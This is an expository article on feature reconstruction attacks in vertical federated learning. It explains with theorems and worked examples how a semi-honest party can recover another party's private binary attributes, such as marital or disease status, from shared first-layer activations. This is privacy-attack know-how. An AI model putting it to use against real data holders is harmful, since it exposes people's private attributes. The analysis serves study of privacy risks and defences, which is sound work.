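# Recovering Binary Features from a Neural Network's Intermediate Values: When the Answer Is Unique and How Hard It Is to Find

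## Private inputs, shared activations and the recovery problem

Vertical federated learning lets organisations that hold different facts about the same people train one machine-learning model without sharing their raw data. Instead, they exchange numbers computed from the data. These numbers must carry information about the people to be useful to the model, so a recipient may be able to work backwards from them. Whether it can recover a private yes/no fact, such as whether someone is married or has tested positive for a disease, depends on what the recipient knows, the linear algebra involved, and how long it can search.

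In vertical federated learning, the participants hold different features of people they have in common, like a table split between its columns. In the horizontal kind, each participant has its own people but all record the same features, as when many phones jointly train a model to predict the next word a user will type. The European Union's *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025) draws the same distinction and warns against assuming that the exchanged data is anonymous.

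Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Reconstruction Attacks and Countermeasures of DNN training in Vertical Federated Learning*, give the example of an online retailer and a social network with many users in common. The retailer wants to recommend products and has browsing histories and order records. The order records serve as labels, the answers the model should learn to predict. The social network has user profiles, which would improve the recommendations. As the active party, the retailer holds the labels, starts the training and receives the social network's numbers. The social network is the passive party, with private features and no labels.

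It is unclear how much of this happens outside research. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Vertical Federated Learning*, described rapid commercial growth and cited WeBank, a Chinese bank that builds risk models with an invoice agency. But Wu, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice*, found very few real deployments. They also tested the field's standard assumption that two parties can match their records exactly. In databases extracted from Wikidata, only 0.2% of the plausible pairs matched in full. Incomplete matching makes it harder to train a good model, but it does not protect the privacy of people whose records do match.

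### What goes forward and what comes back

*Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into three stages. First, the active party defines the task, recruits partners and agrees terms with them. Training comes second and begins with private set intersection, a cryptographic protocol that lets the parties find the users they have in common without revealing their other users.

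Training then runs in rounds. The retailer picks a batch of shared users. The social network feeds its features for those users into its part of the neural network and sends the resulting values, called activations, to the retailer. The retailer combines them with its own activations, computes a prediction and compares it with the labels. From the error it computes gradients, which measure how much the error would change if each activation changed slightly. It sends back the gradients for the activations it received, and the social network uses them to update its weights, the adjustable numbers in its part of the network. The profiles stay with the social network and the labels stay with the retailer throughout training.

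The third stage is inference, the use of the finished model. Zhao and colleagues point out that all parties must take part in every prediction. This matters for privacy because the retailer keeps receiving activations for as long as the model is in service.

### A cut at the input layer

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each neuron in the first layer after the input multiplies every input feature by a weight and adds the products. The network then usually applies a nonlinear function to the sums, such as replacing negative values with zero, and passes the results to the next layer. The organisations have to choose where to cut this chain.

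Ye and colleagues study a cut at the input layer. The passive party computes only its share of the first weighted sums and sends it to the retailer before any nonlinear step. The retailer adds its own share and runs the rest of the network. Because a weighted sum over all the features equals the sum of the two shares, the joint model is the same one the parties would have trained on pooled data. A deeper cut would remove some connections between one party's features and the other's, and could reduce accuracy.

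However, Semenov, Pichugin and colleagues (2024), in *Just a Simple Transformation is Enough for Data Protection*, observe that data is easier to steal the closer the cut is to the input. At the input layer, the passive party's computation is purely linear, which makes the recovery problem easy to write down.

Let the passive party hold n records with d features each, in an n-by-d table X. Let k be the number of neurons in the first layer, and let W be the k-by-d matrix of the passive party's weights, with one row for each neuron. For a single record x the party sends the k numbers z = Wx. For all n records together it sends the n-by-k table

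Z = XWᵀ,

where ᵀ means that rows and columns change places. Each row of Z belongs to one person and each column to one neuron.

### What the observer knows

In the usual threat model, the active party is semi-honest, meaning it follows the protocol exactly but tries to learn what it can from the data it receives. It knows Z, the labels, and its own features and weights, but not X or W.

W changes during training because the passive party adjusts it after every batch. Rows of Z from different rounds therefore come from different weights and cannot be combined into one equation. The active party needs a block of records that went through the same W. It can get one from a single large batch or, more simply, from predictions made after training, when the weights are fixed. Ye and colleagues assume that n exceeds d, which is easy to satisfy because the active party can keep asking for predictions.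 The assumption matters because, with n no larger than d, the columns of X could well span all vectors of length n, and then any pattern of zeros and ones would fit the activations.

The threat model also requires that the active party sees Z unencrypted. Liu and colleagues classify training protocols by what they expose. Their basic protocol keeps data and models private but leaves intermediate results unencrypted, while in stricter protocols the parties encrypt those results too. The recovery from Z described here concerns the basic protocol.

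Ye and colleagues proved that nobody can recover features from the activations alone if the features can take arbitrary real values. Their attack therefore also assumes that some columns of X are binary features, with every entry 0 or 1. This assumption seems modest. In *Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning* (2020), Luo, Wu and colleagues think it reasonable for an active party to know the names, types and value ranges of its partner's features, since it often needs them to justify the model.

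Binary features are also more common in a model's inputs than in the raw data, because one categorical feature can become several binary ones. Blood type, for example, has four categories with no natural order, and numbering them 1 to 4 would give the model an order that does not exist. Engineers instead use one-hot encoding, which replaces the feature with four columns, one for each type, and puts a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the other three.

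### Two recovery problems

Everything now depends on whether the observer has W.

If the observer knows the weights W, then z = Wx is a system of k linear equations in d unknowns, and the observer can try to recover one person's record from that person's row of activations alone. This is the known-weights problem. Luo and colleagues studied a similar problem, in which a bank knows the entire trained model but sees only its final output, a probability for each class. For logistic regression, a model with a single layer of weighted sums, they took logarithms of the probabilities and subtracted neighbouring ones, which gives c − 1 linear equations for c classes. In their worked example, there are three classes, and a financial technology company holds two features that the bank cannot see, a customer's deposit (8,000) and average number of online purchases (3). The bank solved two equations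 for these two unknowns and got 8,011.8 and 3.046, with small errors caused by rounding.

If there are at least as many independent equations as unknowns, basic algebra solves the known-weights problem, whether or not the features are binary. With fewer equations, there are infinitely many real-valued solutions, but restricting the features to zeros and ones leaves only finitely many possible inputs. An input consistent with everything observed is a candidate, and there may be one or several. For example, if a neuron has known weights 3, 5, 9 and 14 and an activation of 17, both (1,0,0,1) and (1,1,1,0) are candidates.

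When the observer does not have W, as in the retailer's case, a single row of Z is useless, because some choice of weights would produce it from almost any input. In this unknown-weights problem, the observer instead uses many people's records at once to look for a whole column of X, which is one feature across all n records. It searches for vectors of zeros and ones in the column span of Z, which is the set of all sums of multiples of Z's columns. The survey by Liu and colleagues lists the two attacks under different protocols. The equation-solving attack needs a model open to the attacker, while the binary attack works with private models and needs only some features to be binary.

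The unknown-weights problem also arises outside federated learning. *Matrix factorization with Binary Components* (2014) poses it as splitting a data matrix into two factors, the first containing only zeros and ones. That version is simpler in one respect, because every hidden column is binary, whereas a social network's table will mix binary columns with continuous ones such as age.

In either setting, the answer can be unique only up to the order of the columns, because swapping two columns of X and the same two columns of W leaves the activations unchanged. The retailer might recover a column of zeros and ones perfectly and still have to work out whether it means "married" or "employed".

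### Why the true features lie in the span

Searching the span of Z for the features makes sense only if every column of X lies in that span. The reverse inclusion always holds, because each column of Z is a linear combination of the columns of X, with one neuron's weights as the coefficients. The span of Z is therefore contained in the span of X, but the observer needs the span of X to be contained in the span of Z.

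The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that one can pick so that none is a combination of the others. W has d columns, and it has full column rank if its rank is d. In that case WᵀW has an inverse, and one can form the k-by-d matrix M = W(WᵀW)⁻¹, for which WᵀM is the identity matrix. Multiplying the activations by M gives

ZM = XWᵀM = X.

So every column of X, binary or not, is a linear combination of the columns of Z, and the two tables have the same column span. The active party cannot compute M because it lacks W, but it doesn't need M to look for binary features. It knows that some combination of the columns it holds yields each true feature, and it can recognize a binary one because every entry is zero or one.

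Full column rank is impossible when k is smaller than d, since a matrix's rank cannot exceed its number of rows. When k is at least d, we should expect full column rank, because a matrix of weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution has it with probability one. Each neuron beyond the d-th also makes the matrix less likely to be close to losing full column rank, which helps when there are rounding errors. Ye and colleagues argue that k will exceed d in practice because designers tend to make the first hidden layer wider than the entire input, and the passive party's features are only part of that input. The six models in the journal version have first layers of 60 to 200 neurons, while the passive party has 6 to 12 features.

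Random initial weights do not guarantee that the weight matrices have full rank after training. Ye and colleagues rely on earlier measurements in which the weight matrices of well-trained networks kept full rank, which is decent evidence but not a proof. The condition on k can also fail. For example, a passive party that one-hot encodes postcodes could have thousands of columns feeding 200 neurons. The span of Z would then have at most 200 dimensions and would generally miss the true features.

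### Hard problems and typical ones

Even when we know that a vector lies in a span, finding it can still be hard. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. A fast method for any NP-hard problem would give fast methods for all of those, and most researchers suspect, without a proof, that no such method exists. A standard example is the subset sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to a given total. The one-neuron puzzle with weights 3, 5, 9 and 14 is a small case of this problem.

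NP-hardness describes a problem's worst instances. Subset sum is NP-hard, but when the weights are 1, 2, 4 and 8, writing the target sum in binary gives the answer. Theorems about random instances, whose entries are drawn from a stated probability distribution, describe how a method performs on typical instances of that kind. A problem can be NP-hard and still be easy on nearly all random instances. Neither kind of theorem applies directly to the weights of a trained network or the profiles of real users, since no adversary chose them to be difficult and they don't come from a textbook distribution.

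### A four-record example

In a small example, the social network has four users (n = 4), each with one binary and one continuous feature (d = 2). The first layer has three neurons (k = 3) with weights (2, 1), (−1, 3) and (0.5, −2). The first user's features are 1 and 0.2, so neuron 1 gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.2.

| User | Binary feature | Continuous feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
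| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 2.2 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 1.7 | −1.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.2 | −0.3 |

The retailer receives only the last three columns of the table. It can see that the neuron 3 column equals −1/14 times the neuron 1 column plus −9/14 times the neuron 2 column, so Z has rank 2. From this the retailer learns that two independent features lie behind the three columns. The column span of Z is a plane in four-dimensional space.

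A column of four zeros and ones can be filled in sixteen ways. The all-zero column lies in every span and carries no information, which leaves fifteen candidates. W has rank 2 here, so the true feature (1,0,1,1) must lie in the plane. The retailer does not know which of the fifteen is the true feature, or whether any of the other fourteen also lie in the plane.

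## How a finite set of input values reduces the number of candidates

The retailer in the four-record example has only fifteen candidates because it knows that one of the social network's features is binary. Without that knowledge, it would have infinitely many candidates, however long it watched the training. Ye and colleagues proved this by rotating the data and the weights together.

### Rotated data gives the same activations

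An orthogonal matrix is a square matrix U for which UᵀU is the identity matrix. Multiplying vectors by U rotates or reflects them, and keeps all lengths and angles. Suppose we replace every record x by Ux and the weights W by WUᵀ. The activations are then

(WUᵀ)(Ux) = W(UᵀU)x = Wx,

the same as before. With two or more features there are infinitely many such matrices U, so infinitely many tables could lie behind the same activations.

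In the four-record example, let U have the rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The first user's features change from (1, 0.2) to (0.76, −0.68), and the first neuron's weights change from (2, 1) to (2, −1). The activation is 2 × 0.76 + (−1) × (−0.68) = 2.2, the same as in the original table. The binary column (1, 0, 1, 1) becomes (0.76, 0.4, 1.32, 0.92), and the original and transformed features fit the retailer's three columns of numbers equally well.

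So far this covers only one fixed set of weights. Training changes them in a way that depends on the data, which might give the rotation away. Ye and colleagues ruled this out by induction. In round t the passive party sends z_t = W_{t−1}x_t, receives the gradient g_t and updates its weights to

W_t = W_{t−1} − η_t g_t x_tᵀ,

where η_t is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Now imagine a second passive party with rotated data, whose weights before round t are W_{t−1}Uᵀ. This is true before the first round because we chose its initial weights that way. It sends W_{t−1}UᵀUx_t = z_t. The active party has therefore seen the same numbers from both and returns the same gradient. The second party's update gives

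W_{t−1}Uᵀ − η_t g_t(Ux_t)ᵀ = (W_{t−1} − η_t g_t x_tᵀ)Uᵀ = W_tUᵀ.

The second party's weights are again the rotated version of the first party's, so the two send identical activations in every round. The proof makes no assumption about how the active party computes g_t, so the theorem also covers a malicious active party that sends made-up gradients.

After training, the weights are frozen and even more changes are possible. For any invertible matrix A, the records Ax and the weights WA⁻¹ give the same activations as x and W. For example, we could replace each customer's age with their age plus three times their marital status, and adjust the weights to match. This would fail during training, because a gradient step would update the two versions differently. *Optimization Geometry of Equivalent Brownian RKHS Representations* (Mohammadigohari and Camps-Valls, 2026) states the general rule.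 Multiplying a model's parameters by an invertible matrix B and then running gradient descent is equivalent to running it on the original parameters with every gradient multiplied by (BᵀB)⁻¹. This factor is the identity only when B is orthogonal.

The theorem proves that the rotated tables are possible, but an observer might still be able to tell from the weights that some are unlikely. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) shows that the observer cannot do this if the initial weights are independent draws from one normal distribution centred on zero, because the rotated weights are then exactly as likely as the original ones.

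Training can still leak information about lengths and angles. Rotations preserve these, so the theorem does not rule out recovering them. Semenov and colleagues derived equations in which a passive party trains repeatedly on the same batch X, and the activations it sends change by −ηXXᵀG from one round to the next, where G is the table of gradients it has just received. The active party knows G, so if it also knows the learning rate η, it can solve for XXᵀ after enough rounds. If all the features are binary, each entry of XXᵀ is the number of features that two people both have.

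### Why the proof fails for Adam

Ye and colleagues' proof extends directly to momentum, which adds up past gradients, but not to RMSprop or Adam, as Semenov and colleagues pointed out. Ye and colleagues had written that it extends directly to all three of these common variants of gradient descent because they use only past gradients.

Adam divides the step for each weight by the typical size of that weight's past gradients. A rotation mixes the weights, so it changes what Adam divides by. For example, if two weights have the gradient (1, 0), Adam's first step changes the first weight by almost exactly the learning rate η and leaves the second unchanged. If we rotate by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (0.71, 0.71) and Adam changes both weights by η. Rotating back gives a change of 1.41η in the first weight. From then on, the original and rotated versions send different activations.

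Li and colleagues had already listed Adam among the methods that preserve only reorderings and sign flips of the coordinates. Mohammadigohari and Camps-Valls proved that, among orthogonal changes of coordinates, only combinations of these preserve standard Adam for every sequence of gradients.

The impossibility proof therefore doesn't cover passive parties that train with Adam, and many probably do. None of these papers gives an attack that exploits this gap. The gap doesn't affect an observer who sees only predictions, because the weights are then frozen and how they were trained doesn't matter. Ye and colleagues' experiments used momentum with a small penalty on large weights, and the theorem covers both.

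### Counting the binary columns in a span

Suppose the retailer now learns that one feature is binary. It can discard the column (0.76, 0.4, 1.32, 0.92) and nearly all the other rotated versions. It can also rule out sign flips, because they turn 1 into −1. Reordering the features is also an orthogonal change, but it leaves zeros and ones unchanged, so the order stays unknown.

A d-dimensional span contains at most 2^d binary vectors, no matter how many records there are, so at most 2^d columns remain.

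To prove this, choose d columns that form a basis of the span and put them in an n-by-d matrix B. A matrix has as many independent rows as independent columns, so there are d people whose rows of B form an invertible d-by-d matrix B′. Every vector v in the span equals Bc for some list c of d coefficients. The entries of v for the d chosen people form a shorter vector v′ = B′c. Since B′ is invertible, c = B′⁻¹v′, so v′ determines c and therefore all of v. If v is binary, v′ is one of the 2^d strings of d zeros and ones, so there are at most 2^d possibilities for v.

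In the four-record example d is 2, and users 1 and 2 have independent rows. The retailer can check in its own table that user 3's row of activations equals user 1's row plus 1.4 times user 2's row, and that user 4's row equals user 1's plus 0.4 times user 2's. Every column in the span obeys the same two rules. The retailer only has to try the possible entries for users 1 and 2:

| Users 1 and 2 | Resulting column | Binary? |
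|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | yes, but carries no information |
| 1, 0 | (1, 0, 1, 1) | yes |
| 0, 1 | (0, 1, 1.4, 0.4) | no |
| 1, 1 | (1, 1, 2.4, 1.4) | no |

The number of candidates has fallen from fifteen to three and then to one, which is the true feature. The retailer still can't recover the continuous feature, which could be (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4), twice that, or that plus the binary column. Knowing that one column is binary barely restricts the continuous ones.

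The reduction grows with the number of records. One of the data sets that Ye and colleagues used has 41,188 bank clients, with eight features on the passive side. There are 2^41,188 binary columns of that length, a number with 12,399 digits, but at most 255 nonzero ones can lie in the span. Each record beyond the first eight can rule out false candidates whose entry for that record is neither 0 nor 1.

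The bound cannot be improved without further assumptions. For example, suppose blood type is encoded as four one-hot columns. Nobody has two blood types, so the sum of any of these columns is also a column of zeros and ones, and all 2⁴ = 16 combinations lie in the span. *Matrix factorization with Binary Components* gives a similar example, and also a bound of 2^(d−1) for combinations whose coefficients must add up to one. That bound applies to the paper's blood sample data, where each measurement is a mixture of cell types whose proportions add up to one.

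The proof also works for features with any finite set of known values. If a feature takes q known values, the d chosen people can have q^d combinations of values, so at most q^d columns are possible. If the feature is age in whole years from 0 to 119 and the span has eight dimensions, the limit is 120⁸, or about 4 × 10¹⁶, which is far less helpful than the limit of 256 for a binary feature.

Adding a constant to each neuron's sum, as most networks do, does not help the passive party either. Ye and colleagues note that the active party can subtract one person's row of activations from all the others, which cancels the constants. The differences in a binary feature are then all 0 or 1 if the subtracted person's value is 0, and all 0 or −1 if it is 1.

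### Colliding inputs when the weights are known

An observer who knows the weights can analyze one person's record at a time. If all d features are binary, there are 2^d possible records before the observer looks at the activations. The observer can identify the record with certainty unless another possible record produces the same activations, which we call a collision.

Two different binary records x and y collide if Wx = Wy, that is, if W(x − y) = 0. Each entry of x − y is −1, 0 or 1. Every nonzero vector with entries from {−1, 0, 1} is also the difference of two binary records, because x can have its 1s where the vector has a 1, and y can have its 1s where the vector has a −1. So W separates all binary records exactly when it maps none of these vectors to zero.

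There are 3^d − 1 nonzero vectors of length d with entries in {−1, 0, 1}, where d is the number of features. A vector and its negative give the same condition, so there are (3^d − 1)/2 conditions to check, or 13 for three features.

For a single neuron with weights w₁, …, w_d, each difference vector gives one equation, such as w₁ + w₂ − w₃ = 0. The weights that satisfy it form a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space of all weights, like a plane in ordinary space. Such a surface has zero volume, and so does any finite collection of them. If the weights come from a continuous distribution, the probability of a collision is therefore zero, and one neuron is enough to identify every binary record. Adding neurons cannot create new collisions, because two records collide only if every neuron's weights satisfy the same equation. An extension of this argument to nonlinear networks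 is the basis for the claim that different texts produce different activations in language models.

Real-valued inputs still require d independent neurons. If a record has m continuous features besides its binary ones, m neurons are too few, because the continuous features can compensate for any change in the binary ones. With m + 1 neurons, the collision argument applies again for almost all weights.

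The weights (1, 2, 3) are one of the exceptions for three binary features, because 1 + 2 = 3. The weights (1, √2, √3) have no collision:

| Record | Weights (1, 2, 3) | Weights (1, √2, √3) | The same, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0,0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0,1,0) | 2 | 1.414 | 1 |
| (0,0,1) | **3** | 1.732 | 2 |
| (1,1,0) | **3** | 2.414 | 2 |
| (1,0,1) | 4 | 2.732 | 3 |
| (0,1,1) | 5 | 3.146 | 3 |
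| (1,1,1) | 6 | 4.146 | 4 |

With the first set of weights, an observer who sees the activation 3 cannot tell (1,1,0) from (0,0,1). The observer can identify each of the other six records from its activation.

To see why the second set has no collisions, suppose a + b√2 + c√3 = 0 for whole numbers a, b and c. Moving a to the other side and squaring gives 2b² + 3c² + 2bc√6 = a². Since √6 is irrational, b or c must be zero. The original equation then has at most one square root left, which is irrational, so all three numbers are zero.

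This proof works for all whole numbers, not only for −1, 0 and 1, but that requires irrational weights. *Sparse Recovery With Integrality Constraints* (2016) contains a similar criterion for recovering vectors of whole numbers with few nonzero entries. It also shows that for rational weights, knowing that the entries are whole numbers is no better than knowing that they are real, since multiplying any rational solution by its denominators gives a whole-number solution. For example, the weights (1, 2, 4) distinguish all binary records, but if the entries can be any whole numbers, (2,0,0) and (0,1,0) both give 2. So with the rational weights that computers store, it matters that the list of possible values is finite.

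Some weights do cause collisions, but only a limited number of records can share an activation. *Matrix factorization with Binary Components* uses the Littlewood–Offord lemma, which bounds this number. If none of the d weights is zero, at most as many binary records can have the same weighted sum as there are ways to choose half of d objects (rounded down). With ten features, the limit is 252 of the 1,024 possible records. Ten equal weights reach it, because the observer then learns only how many features are 1. Even in this worst case, one activation rules out about three quarters of the records.

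### Rounded activations

The claim that one neuron is enough assumes that the observer sees the activation with unlimited precision. In practice a computer reports each activation with a fixed number of bits. If k neurons report b bits each, there are at most 2^(kb) different reports. To give each of the 2^d binary records its own report, we need

kb ≥ d.

A single 32-bit activation can't separate all records with 33 binary features, whatever the weights are.

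The condition is necessary but not sufficient. In the last column of the table, the activations for the weights (1, √2, √3), rounded to whole numbers, take only the values 0 to 4. These values fit into three bits, so kb = d = 3 and the condition holds, but the eight records share five values, so some records can't be told apart. The weights (1, 2, 4) also need three bits, but they give each of the eight records a different value from 0 to 7.

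If all weights lie between −1 and 1, the 2^d activations of one neuron lie in an interval of length at most d, so at least two of them are no more than d/(2^d − 1) apart. With 30 features, that distance is about 3 × 10⁻⁸, so a tiny amount of noise would be enough to make some pairs of records indistinguishable.

More neurons can keep the records' activations much further apart. *An algebraic perspective on integer sparse recovery* (2018) constructs a weight matrix for three neurons and six features that maps every nonzero integer vector with at most three nonzero entries to a vector of length at least √3. Two binary records that differ in one, two or three features therefore produce activations at least 1.73 apart. Activations from real-valued records have no such minimum distance, because the records themselves can be arbitrarily close.

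The condition kb ≥ d easily holds for the tables in Ye and colleagues' experiments, where 60 neurons with 32 bits each send 1,920 bits about a record with at most 12 features. The condition could matter for a passive party with thousands of one-hot columns and few neurons, but it matters less because one-hot encoding limits which records can occur. If the columns encode one of 1,000 postcodes, only 1,000 different records are possible, and ten bits are enough to distinguish them.

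### Whether the attacker needs a prior

Semenov and colleagues concluded from the rotation argument that no feature reconstruction can succeed unless the attacker has a prior, meaning that it knows something about the data's distribution before it sees any activations. Ye and colleagues' attack on binary features is consistent with this conclusion, because knowing that a feature is binary is a prior. It gives probability zero to every table with any number other than 0 or 1 in that column, which excludes almost all the rotated tables.

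Not every prior helps, though. If all features are independent and follow the same normal distribution centred on zero, any rotation of the table is exactly as likely as the table itself, so an attacker who knew this distribution perfectly would be no closer to finding the true features. A prior is useful only if it assigns different probabilities to the table and its rotated versions.

Semenov and colleagues also argued that knowing the weights does not help the attacker. This seems to conflict with the collision argument, but in their setting the passive party secretly multiplies its records by an orthogonal matrix before applying the known weights, so an active party that inverts the weights gets only the rotated records. The rotation protects continuous features but does little to protect binary ones, because it leaves the column span of the table unchanged. The active party can still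 search that span for columns of zeros and ones, as it would if it did not know the weights.

Their experiments with images show the effect of the rotations. They tested UnSplit, an attack that starts with a copy of the passive party's network with random weights, then adjusts both the weights and a guess at the images until the activations match. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, when the passive party had a dense layer, in which every neuron uses every pixel, the mean squared error was 0.00000003 for the activations but 0.27 for the images. With a convolutional layer, the error was higher for the activations (0.02) but much lower for the images (0.05). In the dense case, the attack had found incorrect images and weights that reproduced the activations almost perfectly.

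A convolutional layer applies the same few weights to each small patch of an image. Rotating its weight matrix generally produces a matrix that is no longer a convolution, so an attacker who knows the type of layer can exclude most rotations without knowing anything about the images. Knowledge about the weights can therefore partly replace a prior on the data.

These experiments are weaker evidence that dense layers protect data in general. UnSplit uses a prior that favours smooth images, and it failed even when Semenov and colleagues gave that prior much more weight. A second attack had a public data set of similar images and also failed against dense layers. Since both attackers had prior knowledge, the failures may reflect the limits of these two methods more than the limits of what is possible. The measurements don't all favour dense layers, either. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour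 photographs, the dense network's reconstructions scored slightly better than the convolutional network's on the measure of image similarity that Semenov and colleagues prefer (423 against 455, where lower is better). They also acknowledge that their approach may have little effect on language models, because it relies on continuous inputs and language models take discrete ones.

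## Theorems on when only the true features fit the activations

In the four-record example, the retailer could eliminate every candidate except the true feature. Ye and colleagues expected their attack to normally have this outcome. They argued that combinations of non-binary features are unlikely to take only two values, and that even combinations of binary features usually contain numbers other than 0 and 1. Their argument is plausible but informal, and some exceptions to it are common in real tables.

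### The condition for a unique answer

In *Matrix factorization with Binary Components*, Slawski, Hein and Lutsik gave the exact condition under which only the true features fit a table whose columns are all binary. The coefficients of each combination in their problem add up to one, like the proportions of cell types in their blood samples. The affine hull of a set of columns consists of all their combinations whose coefficients add up to one, including those with negative coefficients. For two different columns, it is the straight line through them.

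The features are unique up to order exactly when the affine hull of the true columns contains no other column of zeros and ones. If it does contain another, that column can replace one of the true ones and, with adjusted weights, reproduce the same data.

A neuron's weights can be any numbers, so the retailer can't assume that the coefficients add up to one. It has to consider the whole span, which always contains the all-zero column. The span of d columns is the affine hull of those columns and the zero column, since the zero column can take whatever coefficient makes the total one. The retailer's condition is therefore that the span contains no binary columns except the true features and the zero column.

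The condition that the linear span of the true feature columns contains no other nonzero binary column is harder to satisfy than the same condition on their affine hull. For example, the line through (1,0,0) and (0,1,0) contains no other binary column, but the plane they span also contains (1,1,0).

### Columns that fit but are not features

One-hot encoding violates the retailer's condition. Sums of distinct blood-type columns are also binary, so the four columns and their sums give 15 nonzero candidates. Ye and colleagues' attack returned all 15 candidates for a similar four-column feature in a data set about forest cover.

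The observer can still recover the blood types, because the four columns for single types are the only nonzero candidates that are not the sum of two other nonzero candidates. The column for "A or B", for example, is the sum of the columns for A and B. The four columns show exactly who shares a blood type with whom, but not which type each group has. The observer may be able to work that out from the group sizes, because the frequencies of blood types are public.

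Since everyone has exactly one blood type, the four blood-type columns add up to a column of ones. The span therefore also contains the complement of every binary feature, which swaps the feature's 0s and 1s. Suppose the table also records who is married, and each blood group includes both married and unmarried people. The span then contains 17 nonzero binary columns: the 15 from the blood types, "married" and "unmarried". The retailer can use the activations to divide its customers correctly into two groups, but it can't tell which group is married without more information, such as one customer's marital status.

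Neurons that add a constant to their sums cause the same ambiguity. After the retailer subtracts one person's row to remove the constants, its search finds the column that marks everyone who differs from that person. If that person is married, the search finds the column for "unmarried".

Ye and colleagues also mention cases where one feature implies another. If every customer with a mortgage owns a home, "owns a home" minus "has a mortgage" is a binary column marking homeowners without a mortgage. The span contains all three columns, and any two of them could be the true features. The retailer sorts the customers into the same three groups whichever two it picks. Ye and colleagues reasonably count this as a privacy leak.

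### Records in which a feature appears alone

Slawski and colleagues proved that the answer is unique in their setting if the table is separable, meaning that each feature has a record in which it is the only 1. To see why, suppose that a combination of the features with coefficients c₁, …, c_d is binary. In the record where only feature j is 1, the combination equals c_j, so c_j must be 0 or 1. The coefficients add up to one, so exactly one of them is 1 and the rest are 0, which means the combination is one of the true features.

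The last step fails for the retailer. Separability still forces every coefficient to be 0 or 1, but several can be 1, so a candidate can be a sum of features. For example, the one-hot columns are separable but have 15 candidates. A sum of features is binary only if nobody has two of them. The retailer's answer is therefore unique if the table is separable and, for every pair of features, at least one person has both.

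A large customer table with a few common features will often meet both requirements, but separability becomes rare as the number of common features grows. With 20 independent features that each apply to half the population, only about one person in a million has a given feature and none of the other 19.

### Random tables of zeros and ones

Fortunately, a table does not have to be separable for the answer to be unique. Slawski and colleagues also considered a random n-by-d table in which each entry is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, independently of the others. They proved that there is a constant c such that, whenever d ≤ n − c, the affine hull contains only the true columns with probability at least

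1 − (1 + o(1)) · 4 · C(d,3) · (3/4)ⁿ − (3/4 + o(1))ⁿ.

Here C(d,3) is the number of ways to choose three of the d columns, and o(1) stands for quantities that shrink to zero as n grows. The last term covers the case where the columns are linearly dependent.

The proof converts each 0 to −1 and uses older results about random columns of 1s and −1s, which we call sign columns. *On linear-combinatorial problems associated with subspaces spanned by {±1}-vectors* (Irmatov, 2024) traces the question to research on associative memories, which are networks that store patterns. Kalai and Linial conjectured that nearly all failures come from combinations of three columns. Odlyzko proved this for d up to n − 10n/ln n, which is positive only when n exceeds about 22,000, and Kahn, Komlós and Szemerédi extended the proof to d up to n minus a constant. According to *On the number of Hadamard matrices via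 anti-concentration* (2018), their result shows that the span of such columns typically contains no sign columns other than the originals and their negatives.

The leading term comes from sums and differences of three columns. If u, v and w are random sign columns, then in any record u + v + w is 1 or −1 unless all three entries are equal, which happens in two of the eight possible cases. The sum is therefore a sign column with probability (3/4)ⁿ. The same is true of u + v − w, u − v + w and −u + v + w, which explains the factor 4.

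For eight features and 100 records, the leading term is

4 × 56 × (3/4)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹¹,

or about 7 in 100 billion. With 30 records it would be 4%.

These figures are estimates, because the theorem gives no rate at which the o(1) terms shrink. Irmatov's proof includes a cruder inequality that holds for every n. Summing it over all sets of three or more columns gives a probability of failure below 0.5% for eight features and 100 records, and below one in ten trillion for 200 records. So a few hundred records are plenty for a random table of this size.

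The same results hold for the retailer's problem if we replace d by d + 1. The zero column becomes a constant column when we translate it into signs. Flipping all the signs in randomly chosen records makes this column as random as the others and doesn't change which combinations consist of 1s and −1s. The leading term for eight features and 100 records rises to about 11 in 100 billion.

### Rare, correlated and continuous features

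Real features are unbalanced and depend on one another, and the random-table theorem covers neither case. For example, few customers have a rare disease, and homeowners are more likely than others to be married.

Imbalance matters because the records needed to rule out a false candidate may be rare. The table below gives the probability that a combination of independent features x, y and z is still binary after 500 records. The columns differ in the share of people who have each feature.

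| Combination | Records that rule it out | Share 50% | Share 10% | Share 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | both x and y | 3 × 10⁻⁶³ | 0.7% | 95% |
| x − y | y without x | 3 × 10⁻⁶³ | 3 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.7% |
| x + y − z | x and y without z, or z without x and y | 3 × 10⁻⁶³ | 3 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.7% |

To test unbalanced tables, Slawski and colleagues generated tables with 500 records and 8, 16 or 24 columns. They varied the probability of a 1 from 0.01 to 0.99 and ran 100 trials for each setting. The only binary columns in the affine hull were the true ones in every trial, except when the probability was very close to 0 or 1. At those extremes, the hull sometimes contained as many as 2^(d−1) binary columns, the maximum possible.

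This fits the table above. Eight columns allow 168 combinations of the form x + y − z, so a survival rate of 1% should leave about one.

Their test is too favourable to the retailer, though, because the affine hull excludes sums such as x + y, whose coefficients add up to two. With 500 records, two independent features that each apply to 1% of people will usually produce a false candidate for the retailer. With the 41,188 records of the bank data set, the probability falls to under 2%.

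More records don't help if the features exclude each other by definition, as blood types do. Correlated features aren't a problem as long as the data include exceptions. If most homeowners are married, a few unmarried ones are enough, because "married" minus "owns a home" equals −1 for them.

Continuous columns usually add no candidates. Suppose b of the d features are binary and the others have a joint continuous distribution, whatever the values of the binary ones. If n is greater than d, then with probability one, no combination that uses a continuous column is binary.

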